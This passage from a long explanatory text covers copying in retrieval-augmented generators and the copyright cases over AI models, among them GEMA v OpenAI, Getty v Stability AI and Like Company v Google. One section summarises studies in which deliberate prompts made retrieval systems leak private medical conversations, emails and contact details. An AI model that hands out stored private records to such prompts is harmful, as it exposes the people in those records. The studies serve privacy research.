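Seri, Malnick and Avidan (2026), in *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models*, use retrieved pictures only to shift the starting noise. Their method, RSD, finds the 50 pictures whose captions best match the prompt. If $z_j$ is a compressed version of picture $j$ and $s_j$ is its caption's similarity to the prompt, the program calculates a weighted average

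$$\mu = \sum_j \alpha_j z_j, \qquad \alpha_j \propto e^{s_j/0.02}$$

and starts from $0.05\,\mu + 0.95\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. An unmodified generator does the rest.

### Products that search before drawing

Google's image model Nano Banana 2 can query Google's image index while it generates, according to Vercel's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview (Nano Banana 2)*. A sample prompt in Google's *Nano Banana image generation* tells the model to find accurate images of a resplendent quetzal and then make a wallpaper of the bird. The newer Nano Banana 2.1 can also use Google Search. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that uses live web search data when generating images. At launch, only paying subscribers could get its extended outputs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*.

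A web search can add text to the input without adding anybody's picture. Another of Google's sample prompts asks for a miniature London with the current weather, which a forecast can supply as text. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products, but that total doesn't show how many followed a web search or how many searches returned pictures.

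### Easier to trace, easier to copy

Retrieval cuts the number of candidate sources from the billions in a training set to perhaps one, five or fifty, and the operator can log and delete these. But the model receives the retrieved picture as part of its input, so it can copy even an obscure photograph that it would never have memorized.

*CPR* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2024), short for copy-protected generation with retrieval, aims to keep the benefit of retrieval while limiting copying. Its guarantee is a form of near access-freeness, which compares a model with a safe one that never had access to the protected picture.

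The public part is Stable Diffusion 2.1, which serves as the safe model. The private part is a store of 2,000 photographs from MSCOCO. When a prompt arrives, the program fetches the closest one, three or five photographs and averages their CLIP descriptors. A version of Stable Diffusion that accepts picture descriptors then uses this average in place of a caption. Averaging keeps what the photographs have in common, perhaps a tower and waves, and weakens details that only one of them has. The program mixes the result with an estimate based on the prompt:

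$$s_{\text{private}} = w_0\,s(\text{prompt}) + w_1\,s(\text{average descriptor})$$

Here $s$ is the model's score, which is the direction in which to move the noisy picture. The weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ set how much the retrieved photographs count. This mixture can still copy a photograph, so CPR combines the mixture with the public model during denoising.

The first algorithm, CPR-KL, averages the public and private scores at every step. It aims for a model that gives each output $y$ the probability

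$$p(y) = \frac{\sqrt{q_{\text{public}}(y)\,q_{\text{private}}(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the public model has a one in a million chance of producing the retrieved lighthouse photograph and the private model has a 40% chance. Each splits its remaining probability equally between two new pictures. The combined model then copies the photograph about 0.08% of the time, which is 500 times less often than the private model but 800 times more often than the public one.

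The guarantee allows this because it limits only the average difference from the public model. That limit is $2\log_2(1/Z)$, or 0.73 bits in this example, but the copy is almost 10 bits more likely than under the public model.

CPR-KL doubles the computation because it runs two models at every step. CPR-Choose uses one or the other. One version, CPR-Alt, switches between them at regular intervals. Another, CPR-Min, picks whichever has the larger error, to approximate the smaller of the two probabilities. If $J$ is the set of steps that use the private model, the limit is

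$$k = b\sum_{t \in J}\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the strength of the noise at step $t$ and $b$ is a ceiling on how far apart the two models can be. A private step adds $4b$ to the limit when $\sigma_t$ is 0.5 and $100b$ when it is 0.1. Using the private photographs in the early, noisy steps therefore costs much less than using them near the end. This limit applies to every output and not just to the average.

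The proof for CPR-KL assumes nearly exact scores and a very large number of very small steps, and the proof for CPR-Choose assumes that the ceiling $b$ exists. Golatkar and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can compute the true value of $k$, because diffusion models don't provide exact probabilities. A photographer whose picture is in the store would therefore know that a limit exists but not its value.

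They tested how well the pictures matched their prompts with TIFA, a benchmark that uses questions about each picture. Stable Diffusion alone scored 81.4.

| Photographs retrieved | Retrieved photographs only | Unprotected mixture | CPR-KL | CPR-Min | CPR-Alt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.45 | 80.49 | 83.16 | 81.92 | 83.17 |
| 3 | 73.81 | 82.06 | 82.67 | 82.02 | 82.57 |
| 5 | 74.96 | 82.21 | 82.78 | 82.25 | 82.63 |

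CPR's best result, 83.17, is a modest gain, but it beat the unprotected mixture while adding protection. CPR retrieved only one photograph for this result, which left nothing to average, so the protection depended entirely on the public model.

The evidence that CPR reduces copying is weaker. Its pictures were less similar to the retrieved photographs when measured with CLIP, but CLIP did badly in Somepalli and colleagues' test of partly copied pictures. CPR's guarantee also doesn't cover anything the public model had already memorized. That model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, may have memorized some images, since Webster obtained template copies from Stable Diffusion 2.

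### Counting copies of retrieved pictures

Seri and colleagues counted likely copies in their more recent work on RSD, which offers no guarantee. They generated 5,000 pictures with each of three models for each of three collections (photographs, anime and paintings), then used SSCD to compare every picture with the whole collection.

At most 0.32% of the pictures, or 16 in 5,000, had a similarity above 0.5 to a stored picture. Without retrieval, the same models reached up to 0.44%. Real pictures that the researchers kept out of the collections passed the threshold much more often, 3.8% to 6.0% of the time, because pictures of the same subject often look alike. Some of RSD's matches may therefore not be copies.

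The low rate depends on how little the retrieved pictures contribute. Raising their share of the starting point from 5% to 10% pushed the match rate above that of the model without retrieval. In one example, a prompt for a metallic suitcase produced one at 5%, but at 10% the suitcase had the dark fabric of the retrieved one. ImageRAG gives the generator whole reference pictures instead of a faint average, so RSD's rate is weak evidence of how often ImageRAG would copy.

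Choosing a system by its quality score alone can also favour copying. FID, a standard measure, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, and a lower score is better. In one set-up, returning the nearest stored picture without generating anything scored 14.0, while RSD at its default settings scored 21.1 with the same model.

### Text copied from retrieval stores

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how easily someone could extract text from a store. They built one store from about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and another from 200,000 doctor-patient conversations. In each test, they sent 250 prompts designed to make the system fetch records and repeat them. The table shows how often the answer included at least 20 tokens copied word for word from the store.

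| Store | Model | Prompts on random topics | Prompts seeking particular information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | Llama 2 7B | 43% | 47% |
| Medical conversations | Llama 2 13B | 38% | 22% |
| Medical conversations | GPT-3.5 | 46% | 73% |
| Emails | Llama 2 7B | 22% | 18% |
| Emails | Llama 2 13B | 38% | 47% |
| Emails | GPT-3.5 | 46% | 52% |

These rates show that a store of private records can leak badly when the operator relies on the model to keep them private. They don't measure how often ordinary users receive copied text, because the models are now old and the prompts were deliberate attacks.

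Reordering the retrieved records by relevance had almost no effect. Summarising them first cut copying in response to random prompts by about half, but it didn't reliably protect particular details, since a good summary keeps them. Refusing to fetch records that matched the request poorly reduced leaks but made the answers somewhat worse.

### Retrieval and leaks of training data

Zeng and colleagues also found that retrieval can make a model leak less of its training data. They used 5,000 prompts to try to recover personal details from GPT-Neo 1.3B, whose training data included the Enron emails. In a separate test, they gave it the beginnings of 1,000 training emails and counted the continuations that closely matched the originals.

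| Text added to the prompt | Email addresses from training | Phone numbers from training | Email addresses from the store | Phone numbers from the store | Emails continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | – | – | 213 |
| Random characters | 62 | 17 | – | – | 211 |
| Wikipedia passages | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Emails from another source | 4 | 17 | 20 | 65 | 33 |

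Leaks of email addresses almost stopped when the system retrieved from a harmless store such as Wikipedia. With a store of other people's emails, the system leaked 82 phone numbers, most of them from the store, compared with 27 for the model on its own.

These were single requests. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, ran ten-turn conversations with three other models trained on the Enron emails. They used Wikipedia as the retrieval store and checked that it contained none of the contact details they were looking for. The table gives the average number of real contact details leaked per conversation.

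| Model | History cleared, no retrieval | History cleared, retrieval | Full history, no retrieval | Full history, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.68 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| Pythia 12B | 1.87 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 1.16 |

Retrieval reduced leaks by 74% to 83% when the system cleared earlier messages at each turn, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept them, as chatbots normally do. Keeping even one earlier exchange raised leaks to about the same level as keeping the full history.

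Most of the protection came from having extra text in the input. With the history cleared, randomly chosen Wikipedia passages had at least 91% of the effect of retrieved ones. Zeng and colleagues had credited retrieval itself because random characters worked less well, but 50 tokens of random characters may be a poor substitute for real passages. Retrieval therefore looks like an unreliable way to protect training data, although neither study tested a current commercial model.

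### What a retrieval log proves

A retrieval log proves that a document or picture was available to the model, but not that the model used it. Segmind's *Web Search Grounding* explains how developers who use Google's text and image models through Segmind can see the search queries and sources. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 lists two provenance tools, standard metadata and an invisible watermark, which help establish that a picture came from OpenAI's products. The card doesn't mention a record of what a search fetched.

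A log of the model's whole input can sometimes rule out a source for exact text. If an answer contains an email address that isn't in the input, the model either memorized the address or guessed it. Guessing is easy with Enron addresses because most of the leaked ones were a first and last name joined by a dot. If the address was in the input, the model may have copied it, memorized it or both.

The log has to include the conversation as well as the retrieved documents. In Khaderi and colleagues' main experiment, 29% to 53% of the matching contact details were already in the input. Nearly all of these came from the attacker's first message, and none came from the retrieved passages. If the log had held only the passages, all of these details would have looked memorized.

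Copying can rarely be tested as clearly in pictures, because a generator can borrow a shape or a colour without reproducing anything exactly. The operator can instead regenerate the picture from the same noise with different retrieved pictures, which takes far less compute than retraining. When Seri and colleagues gave each prompt the pictures retrieved for another prompt, the CLIP score for how well the results matched the prompt fell from 0.42 to 0.27 for one model. The retrieved pictures clearly affected the output, although very few outputs closely resembled any one of them.

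RSD's log could also list each picture's weight in the average. A picture whose caption has a similarity of 0.80 gets 2.7 times the weight of one at 0.78. These weights are shares of the average, which makes up only 5% of the starting point. Paying photographers by these weights would mistake a picture's share of the average for its share of the finished picture.

### Deleting a source

Deleting a picture from the store ends its influence only if no other part of the system has learned from it. Golatkar and colleagues suggest training small add-ons for private pictures that are unlike the public model's data. An operator who does this has to delete the add-on as well as the picture. Seri and colleagues trained a network to predict RSD's average from the prompt alone, and it worked nearly as well as retrieval. An operator who switched to that network could delete a photograph from the store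 and still generate pictures shaped by it.

The generator may also have trained on another copy of the photograph. When a product searches the live web, its operator doesn't control the store. A photographer can take a picture down from her own site, but the next search may find it on someone else's.

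## What courts have found about copies inside models

A photographer who can't get a company to remove her picture from its product may sue. Courts can order companies to hand over training data and internal messages that researchers rarely see. They have also begun to decide whether a model's weights can themselves be an unlawful copy. So far, their rulings have depended heavily on which works and outputs the claimants submitted as evidence.

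### What a claimant has to prove

A developer might copy a photograph when it downloads the training set, when training fixes the photograph in the weights, or when the model generates an image. Courts treat these as separate acts, so a claimant can win on one and lose on another.

Under US law, the claimant must show copying and substantial similarity. Few claimants have direct proof of copying, so they usually show that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are alike in ways that coincidence wouldn't explain. If the claimant's photograph is in the training set, access is easy to prove. A judge or jury decides similarity separately by comparing the works.

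An influence score can't replace that comparison. A photograph can score highly because the model learned something from it that nobody owns, such as how light looks in fog. The score can also be near zero for a photograph the model copied, if the training set contained duplicates of it. A reliable score might help show that an output came from the claimant's work rather than another source, but current scores are weak evidence about any single picture.

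US courts have also rejected the claim that training on a work makes every output an infringement. Lemley and Cooper cite *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which a California court dismissed that claim in 2024. A federal court in New York has let claims against OpenAI proceed where the claimants pointed to specific outputs that resembled their works.

### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. According to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), very simple prompts made ChatGPT output complete lyrics, including those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". SUISA is GEMA's Swiss counterpart, so it has an interest in the outcome. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) more cautiously describes GEMA's case as being about lyrics reproduced largely word for word. GEMA also complained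 that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to their authors, so some outputs evidently contained mistakes.

OpenAI answered that its models reflect statistical correlations across the whole dataset and don't store particular texts. As Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* explains, OpenAI also argued that any lyrics in the output resulted from users' prompts, which it doesn't control.

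On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I largely ruled for GEMA. In its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the court held that comparing a work with a model's output from a simple prompt can establish that the model has memorized the work. It also held that memorization is a form of reproduction under German copyright law, because the model holds the work in a fixed form that a person can indirectly make perceptible.

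The court therefore inferred from the outputs that the model's weights contained the lyrics. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, which criticizes some of the ruling's language, reports that the judges considered the matches too long, complex and close to be a coincidence. The judges did not decide how the weights hold the lyrics, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

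The research on books supports this reasoning for long matches, since models almost never continue an unfamiliar novel word for word. Haviv and colleagues' objection to prompts that contain part of the work barely applies here, because a simple request for a song supplies very little of its text. But if a chatbot had searched the web before answering, the same comparison would prove nothing about its weights, because it could have copied the lyrics from a page it fetched.

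The ruling doesn't make it unlawful to collect lyrics for training. Förster (2026) points out that GEMA's claims about training challenged only the copies in the model, and that a German exception for text and data mining covers the earlier copying needed to assemble a dataset. The court held that this exception doesn't cover lyrics that remain in the model. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision applies only to the lyrics in dispute. In July 2026, however, a Munich court reached a similar conclusion about six works and Suno's song generator.

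The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter that hid the lyrics from users would leave them in the weights, so it presumably wouldn't satisfy the order to stop storing them. The judgment isn't final, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### Getty v Stability AI

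A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court of Justice in England decided *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a case about Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs and video, accused Stability AI of scraping millions of items from its websites. The court ruled on only part of the original case because Getty dropped much of it shortly before closing arguments.

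| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying during training | Dropped by Getty | No evidence that the training took place in the UK |
| Copying in generated images | Dropped by Getty | Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples |
| Importing and distributing a model that is an "infringing copy" | Dismissed | The judge found that the weights had never contained a copy |
| Use of Getty's trade marks in generated watermarks | Succeeded in part | Some users of early versions had probably seen the watermarks |

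Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy under a provision that covers any imported article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright. Training involves making temporary copies, and Stability accepted that it had used at least some of Getty's works in training. Getty did not argue that the model was a copy of its photographs or stored any of them, and its argument did not depend on what the weights contained.

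Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point contain a copy. In an earlier case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second in which it contained a protected work. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained a protected work.

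Professor Brox, Stability's expert, supported this by comparing sizes. One dataset used in training is about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions are 3.44 gigabytes, roughly one part in 64,000. The weights therefore can't hold every training picture, but they could hold some, since 3.44 gigabytes is enough for about 34,000 compressed photographs of 100 kilobytes each. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can memorize pictures and produce nearly identical ones. The judge accepted this, but found no evidence that the model had memorized any of Getty's works.

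### What the watermarks proved

Getty did better with its watermarks, grey banners with its name or its iStock brand's. Stable Diffusion sometimes put distorted versions of them on new pictures. The experts explained that a model probably has to train on many different pictures with the same watermark to do this, because training many times on one watermarked picture would make it memorize the whole picture. A generated watermark is therefore good evidence that Getty's pictures were in the training data, but it doesn't identify any particular photograph.

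Getty's team wrote prompts to produce watermarks and submitted the outputs that contained them. The judge then asked whether at least one person in the UK had probably seen a watermark in real use.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Watermarked images from Getty's experiments | Had a UK user probably seen a watermark? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 19 | Yes, Getty and iStock |
| 1.3 | 16 | Yes, Getty and iStock |
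| 1.4 | 22 | Yes, Getty and iStock |
| 2.0 | 16 | Yes, Getty only |
| 2.1 | 22 | Yes, Getty only |
| XL | 1 | No evidence |
| 1.6 | 3 | No evidence |

These counts can't be turned into rates because they leave out most of the failed attempts. In its main experiments, Getty made 2,600 attempts with XL and 1.6 and produced no watermarks. The four images in the table came from other tests. Stability's internal messages help explain the change, as they show that staff had seen many watermarks while developing XL and discussed removing watermarked pictures from the training data before its release.

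For the earlier versions, the judge relied partly on ordinary users' experience. One user who asked for "vector art" of a factory got pictures with the iStock watermark, and another who asked for a Japanese temple garden got a Getty watermark. The judge found trade mark infringement based on three example images, and called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

In a further ruling in December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge noted that Stability had retired all the relevant versions. She allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she thought reasonable lawyers might disagree about, and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. She also wanted the court's order to record that Getty had abandoned its claims about training and outputs, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them.

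Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing, which took place in November 2026. The court does not appear to have issued a judgment by early December.

### How far the two rulings conflict

Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, contrasts the English ruling with the Munich one as an example of how countries may diverge. The Munich judges found that the weights contained the lyrics, while the English judge described Stable Diffusion's weights as purely the product of learned patterns and features.

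But the claimants had also presented very different cases. GEMA named nine sets of lyrics and showed that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Getty accepted that the weights contained no copies but argued that the model infringed anyway. Under the English judge's reasoning, weights that did contain a memorized photograph might well be an infringing copy. She also found that downloading a model from abroad would count as importing it. No English court has yet decided a case with evidence that a model's weights contain a memorized photograph.

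The choice of works also mattered in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US case where a judge ruled in 2025 that training on the claimants' books was fair use. Taylor Wessing contrasts the case with the German one because an expert could get no more than fifty words out of any of Meta's models. Llama 3.1 70B had barely memorized *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first named claimant. It had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book, but J. K. Rowling wasn't a claimant.

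### The US cases about image generators

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and other companies. Lemley and Cooper report that in 2023 the court dismissed the artists' claim that the model itself was an infringing derivative work. In August 2024, the same court let amended copyright claims proceed, including the allegation that Stable Diffusion contains the artists' works in compressed form. The court decided only that the allegation was plausible enough to investigate.

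Getty is also suing Stability in California, where the fact that the training happened outside the UK isn't an obstacle. In April 2026, Judge Trina Thompson refused to dismiss most of the suit, including the copyright and trade mark claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Getty alleges that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs. At this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling isn't evidence that they are.

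Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed about three months later. According to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), the studios focus on what users can generate, including convincing copies of characters and settings from Star Wars and Marvel. In a related case against the Chinese company MiniMax, they cite an image of Spider-Man and Supergirl.

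Most of the replication tests described earlier would miss such images, but copyright can still protect the characters. The studios therefore don't need to prove that Midjourney reproduced a particular film still, though they may have to argue similarity separately for each output.

Midjourney replied that it doesn't regurgitate training material but learns patterns and techniques as an artist would. It said that it can't actively police tens of millions of users, and that the studios could have sent takedown notices. The studios answered that Midjourney already filters violent and adult images and could also filter images of their characters.

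This case may eventually produce much better evidence about training. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) summarises an agreement about Midjourney's training data that a magistrate judge approved on 29 September 2026. Midjourney must give the studios' outside lawyers and experts a complete copy of the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The copy must include captions and any image descriptors that Midjourney kept. A named person must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that the company left nothing out.

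With this data, the experts could count how often a character appears and search for the closest match to any output, which outsiders have never been able to do for Midjourney. Counterfactual retraining would require more than the data.

The two suits against Midjourney are now one case, and the court hasn't ruled on infringement. In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to reject the claim that it is liable for contributing to its users' infringement, citing a Supreme Court ruling on internet providers. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. The motion was pending in October.

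### When is a model a copy?

Lemley and Cooper write that US courts haven't decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorized. US copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, with a machine if necessary. A DVD clearly qualifies, even though it needs a player. But a DVD plays the same film every time, while a model might produce a memorized page once in a thousand attempts.

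They expect courts to take a functional approach, finding that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Under that approach, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book, but probably not of *Sandman Slim*. The approach would also fit both European rulings, since ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts and Getty didn't show that Stable Diffusion had memorized any photograph.

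Lemley and Cooper offer this as a prediction about current law and consider the result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in some of these cases, including *Andersen* and *Kadrey*, but had no clients as of July 2026.

Under the test, courts would have to decide how easy extraction must be, and for whom. Suppose a passage has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing each time someone enters a particular prompt. Someone would need about 69,000 attempts for an even chance of getting it. Few chatbot users would try that, but a researcher with the weights could automate the attempts. A better extraction method could also make an existing model count as a copy, even if its weights hadn't changed.

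Cooper and Grimmelmann take a broader view in *The Files are in the Computer*, arguing that a model contains a copy of whatever it has memorized. An advantage of this view is that whether a model contains a copy depends on the model, not on its users' skill or patience. But it could cover text that nobody will ever see in an output, such as most of the text that counted as memorized in *The Da Vinci Code*.

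OpenAI's answer to GEMA, by contrast, suggests treating weights as statistics rather than copies. This argument is weak for works that a model readily reproduces, because a compressed music file also stores numbers instead of sound and can still be a copy. TechnoLlama objects more narrowly that copyright gives authors control over reproduction, not memorization, so what matters is whether the model can reproduce the work. In practice, this is close to Lemley and Cooper's test.

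Whether a model's weights count as a copy of the works it was trained on would affect what a company has to do after losing. Stability blocked certain prompts, which was enough for Getty to drop its claim about outputs. If the weights were an unlawful copy, blocking prompts wouldn't be enough, and anyone who distributed the model might also be distributing the copied work.

The New York litigation against OpenAI may not settle the question soon. OpenAI and its co-defendants have asked for judgment without a trial, and the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, opposed them on fair use in an October 2026 brief.

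### What trial evidence leaves out

Lawyers choose examples to prove a point, so their examples are a poor guide to what models usually do. The witness who selected Getty's prompts testified that she cared only about producing watermarks, even if the pictures were ugly or absurd. Many of her prompts were long captions from Getty's website. Experts for both sides agreed that using such prompts probably overstates how often watermarks appear.

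Getty tried to show that real people use captions this way. It searched 470,000 prompts from its own image generator and found 690, or about 0.15%, that shared at least five words with one of its captions. The prompts came from Getty's customers, and its witness effectively accepted that Stable Diffusion's users behave differently.

Stability generated 4,000 images with each of four versions of its model, using 1,000 prompts that real users had written, and found almost no watermarks. But the samples were too small to rule out rare ones. Even if none of 4,000 independent images had a watermark, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.075%, or 750 per million. A rate that low could still produce many watermarked images, because users of Stability's DreamStudio service had already made 170 million images by October 2022. The judge therefore had good reason not to treat the experiments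 as proof that watermarks never appeared.

Stability held much better evidence in the more than 243 million images that DreamStudio users had generated. Even a modest random sample could have given a useful estimate of the watermark rate. Its lawyers said that transferring them all would take 472 hours and that storing them would be very expensive. Getty didn't pursue the images. The court needed to find only one probable sighting in the UK for each version, so it never had to work out the rate.

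Other evidence may exist but never become public. Getty removed the names of people who had written to it about watermarks, so Stability couldn't call them as witnesses to ask which model they had used. Midjourney's training data will go to storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control. Researchers won't be able to search it, and if the case settles, the public may never learn what the experts found.

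## What copyright cases show about retrieved articles

GEMA won most of its case in Munich by persuading the court that the model's weights contained song lyrics. A publisher suing over a chatbot that searches the web has to show instead that the system fetched its article and that the answer took more from it than the law allows.

### Like Company v Google

Like Company runs several Hungarian news websites. It sued Google in Budapest, claiming that Google had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the sites' articles and that Gemini had reproduced them for users between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court sent the EU's highest court four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

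Like Company relies on the press publishers' right rather than copyright. A 2019 EU directive created this right, which lets publishers control how online services copy their publications and make them available to the public.

Before the judges decide such a case, an independent adviser called an advocate general may propose an answer. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, finds nothing to support the assumption that the articles were in Gemini's training data, so he advises the court not to answer the training questions, which he considers hypothetical. He presumes, however, that the chatbot used the articles to answer users' questions. He concludes that retrieval is an "online use" of a press publication, which the right covers, but that training is not.

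He discusses training anyway, warning that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. He thinks training involves copying, but that the EU's text and data mining exception generally permits it. Publishers can opt out of that exception.

After the hearing in March 2026, TechnoLlama complained that the Advocate General had used "training", "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably, although an answer drawn from a live search may have no connection with the training data. The opinion of 3 November distinguishes training from live search.

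### The dolphin article

There is reason to doubt the presumption that Gemini fetched the articles. In July 2023 one of Like Company's sites reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the site's article about the plan. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini described a 1,000-cubic-metre pool that measured 25 by 15 metres and had a depth of 5 metres, and mentioned critics who feared that the dolphins wouldn't adapt. None of this was in the article. The figures don't agree with each other either, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres if it were 5 metres deep throughout.

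The user's question had named the website, the singer, the dolphins and the lake. Gemini could have written its answer from the question alone and invented the rest, or it could have fetched the article and embellished it. A record of the model's input would show which happened, but a publisher wouldn't normally have one. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, called the Hungarian court's request "factually murky".

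Hong reports in Courthouse News that when a judge at the hearing asked Google's lawyers about memorization, one replied that the model "constructs text probabilistically" from learned patterns and doesn't retrieve stored passages. He conceded that memorization couldn't be ruled out completely, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles. This may be a reasonable answer about training, but it doesn't help much with retrieval, because a model with an article in its input still chooses every word by probability, and the article can make its own next word by far the most probable.

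### When a retrieved article counts as copied

A RAG system may copy an article twice, once when it fetches the page for the model and again in the answer. Szpunar calls copies made during fetching "technical reproductions" and says they are sometimes legally relevant and sometimes freely permitted.

The Court of Justice of the European Union summarises his test as two factors. The first is whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, particularly by getting round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall. The second is whether the answer merely reports the article's facts or reuses its form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo reads the opinion as meaning that either factor can be enough for infringement.

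| How the chatbot reached the article | Answer gives only the facts | Answer recognisably reuses the expression and replaces the article |
|---|---|---|
| Openly available page | Permitted | Can infringe |
| By getting round a paywall or a block on bots | Can infringe | Can infringe |

Suppose a newspaper reports that a storm has damaged a lighthouse and that repairs will cost €40,000. A chatbot may fetch the open page and repeat both facts, even if no other newspaper has the story. The answer becomes risky if it also follows the reporter's opening scene, the order of the story and the distinctive phrases. Changing some of the words won't necessarily help, because Szpunar doesn't accept that paraphrasing alone avoids infringement.

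A publisher therefore can't win just by proving that its article caused an answer. Even if the newspaper could show from a complete log that the €40,000 came only from its page, it would have no claim if the chatbot had taken only the fact. The right protects a publisher's investment in producing an article but doesn't give it a monopoly over the news.

A publisher needs different evidence to show infringement of its right to control making an article available to the public. Szpunar would generally find an infringement of that right only if the article's expression is systematically recognisable in answers to users' questions about it. One striking answer wouldn't show that, so a publisher would need a sample of answers, ideally chosen without knowing which ones contained copies.

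Google would be responsible for infringing answers if they were inherent in its business model, or if it hadn't taken credible and effective measures against them. But the dolphin answer, Like Company's only example, doesn't appear to meet the test. Its details are mostly invented, so it can't have taken much of the article's expression, whether or not Gemini had fetched the article.

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents the opinion as a defeat for the company. The opinion does go against Google on whether retrieval can infringe copyright, but if the EU court follows it, Google would avoid a ruling on training and might well win the case in Hungary. The opinion doesn't bind the EU court, which was still deliberating in early December 2026. After the EU court rules, the Hungarian court will have to apply that ruling to the facts.

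### Arguments that retrieval is allowed

Szpunar rejects Google's argument that a publisher who leaves an article freely accessible implicitly agrees to its use by chatbots. According to CEPA, a think tank, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz makes a related argument that summarising an open article doesn't communicate it to a new public, because everyone on the internet could already read it. Guadamuz also points out that a chatbot's answer is mostly private.

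In another case later in November, Szpunar took a position that counts against the "new public" argument. He considered that an online service performs an autonomous act within the publisher's exclusive right when it reuses an article the publisher has already put online (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). That case concerns payment under a Belgian law, so it doesn't decide what counts as reuse by a chatbot.

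In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, Bonadio (2026) relies instead on the directive's exemption for "very short extracts". Bonadio argues that summaries produced by retrieval fall outside the publishers' right if they paraphrase content within that limit. This is a good argument for a sentence or two that answers a narrow question, but it is harder to apply to an answer that recounts a whole article.

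In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, and objects most to the assumption that publishers can bargain with companies like Google. If they can't, a right to refuse may bring them little money even when a court upholds it.

### Advance Local Media v Cohere

Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic* and the *Guardian*, have much stronger examples in a New York case against Cohere, the Canadian company behind the Command language models. In *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, Judge McMahon (2025) describes the 75 Cohere answers they submitted. The publishers say that 50 include verbatim copies of their work and that the other 25 mix verbatim copying with close paraphrase.

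Given the prompt "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter", one of several, Command allegedly replied with eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article, with very minor changes. Those paragraphs can't have come from the nine-word prompt.

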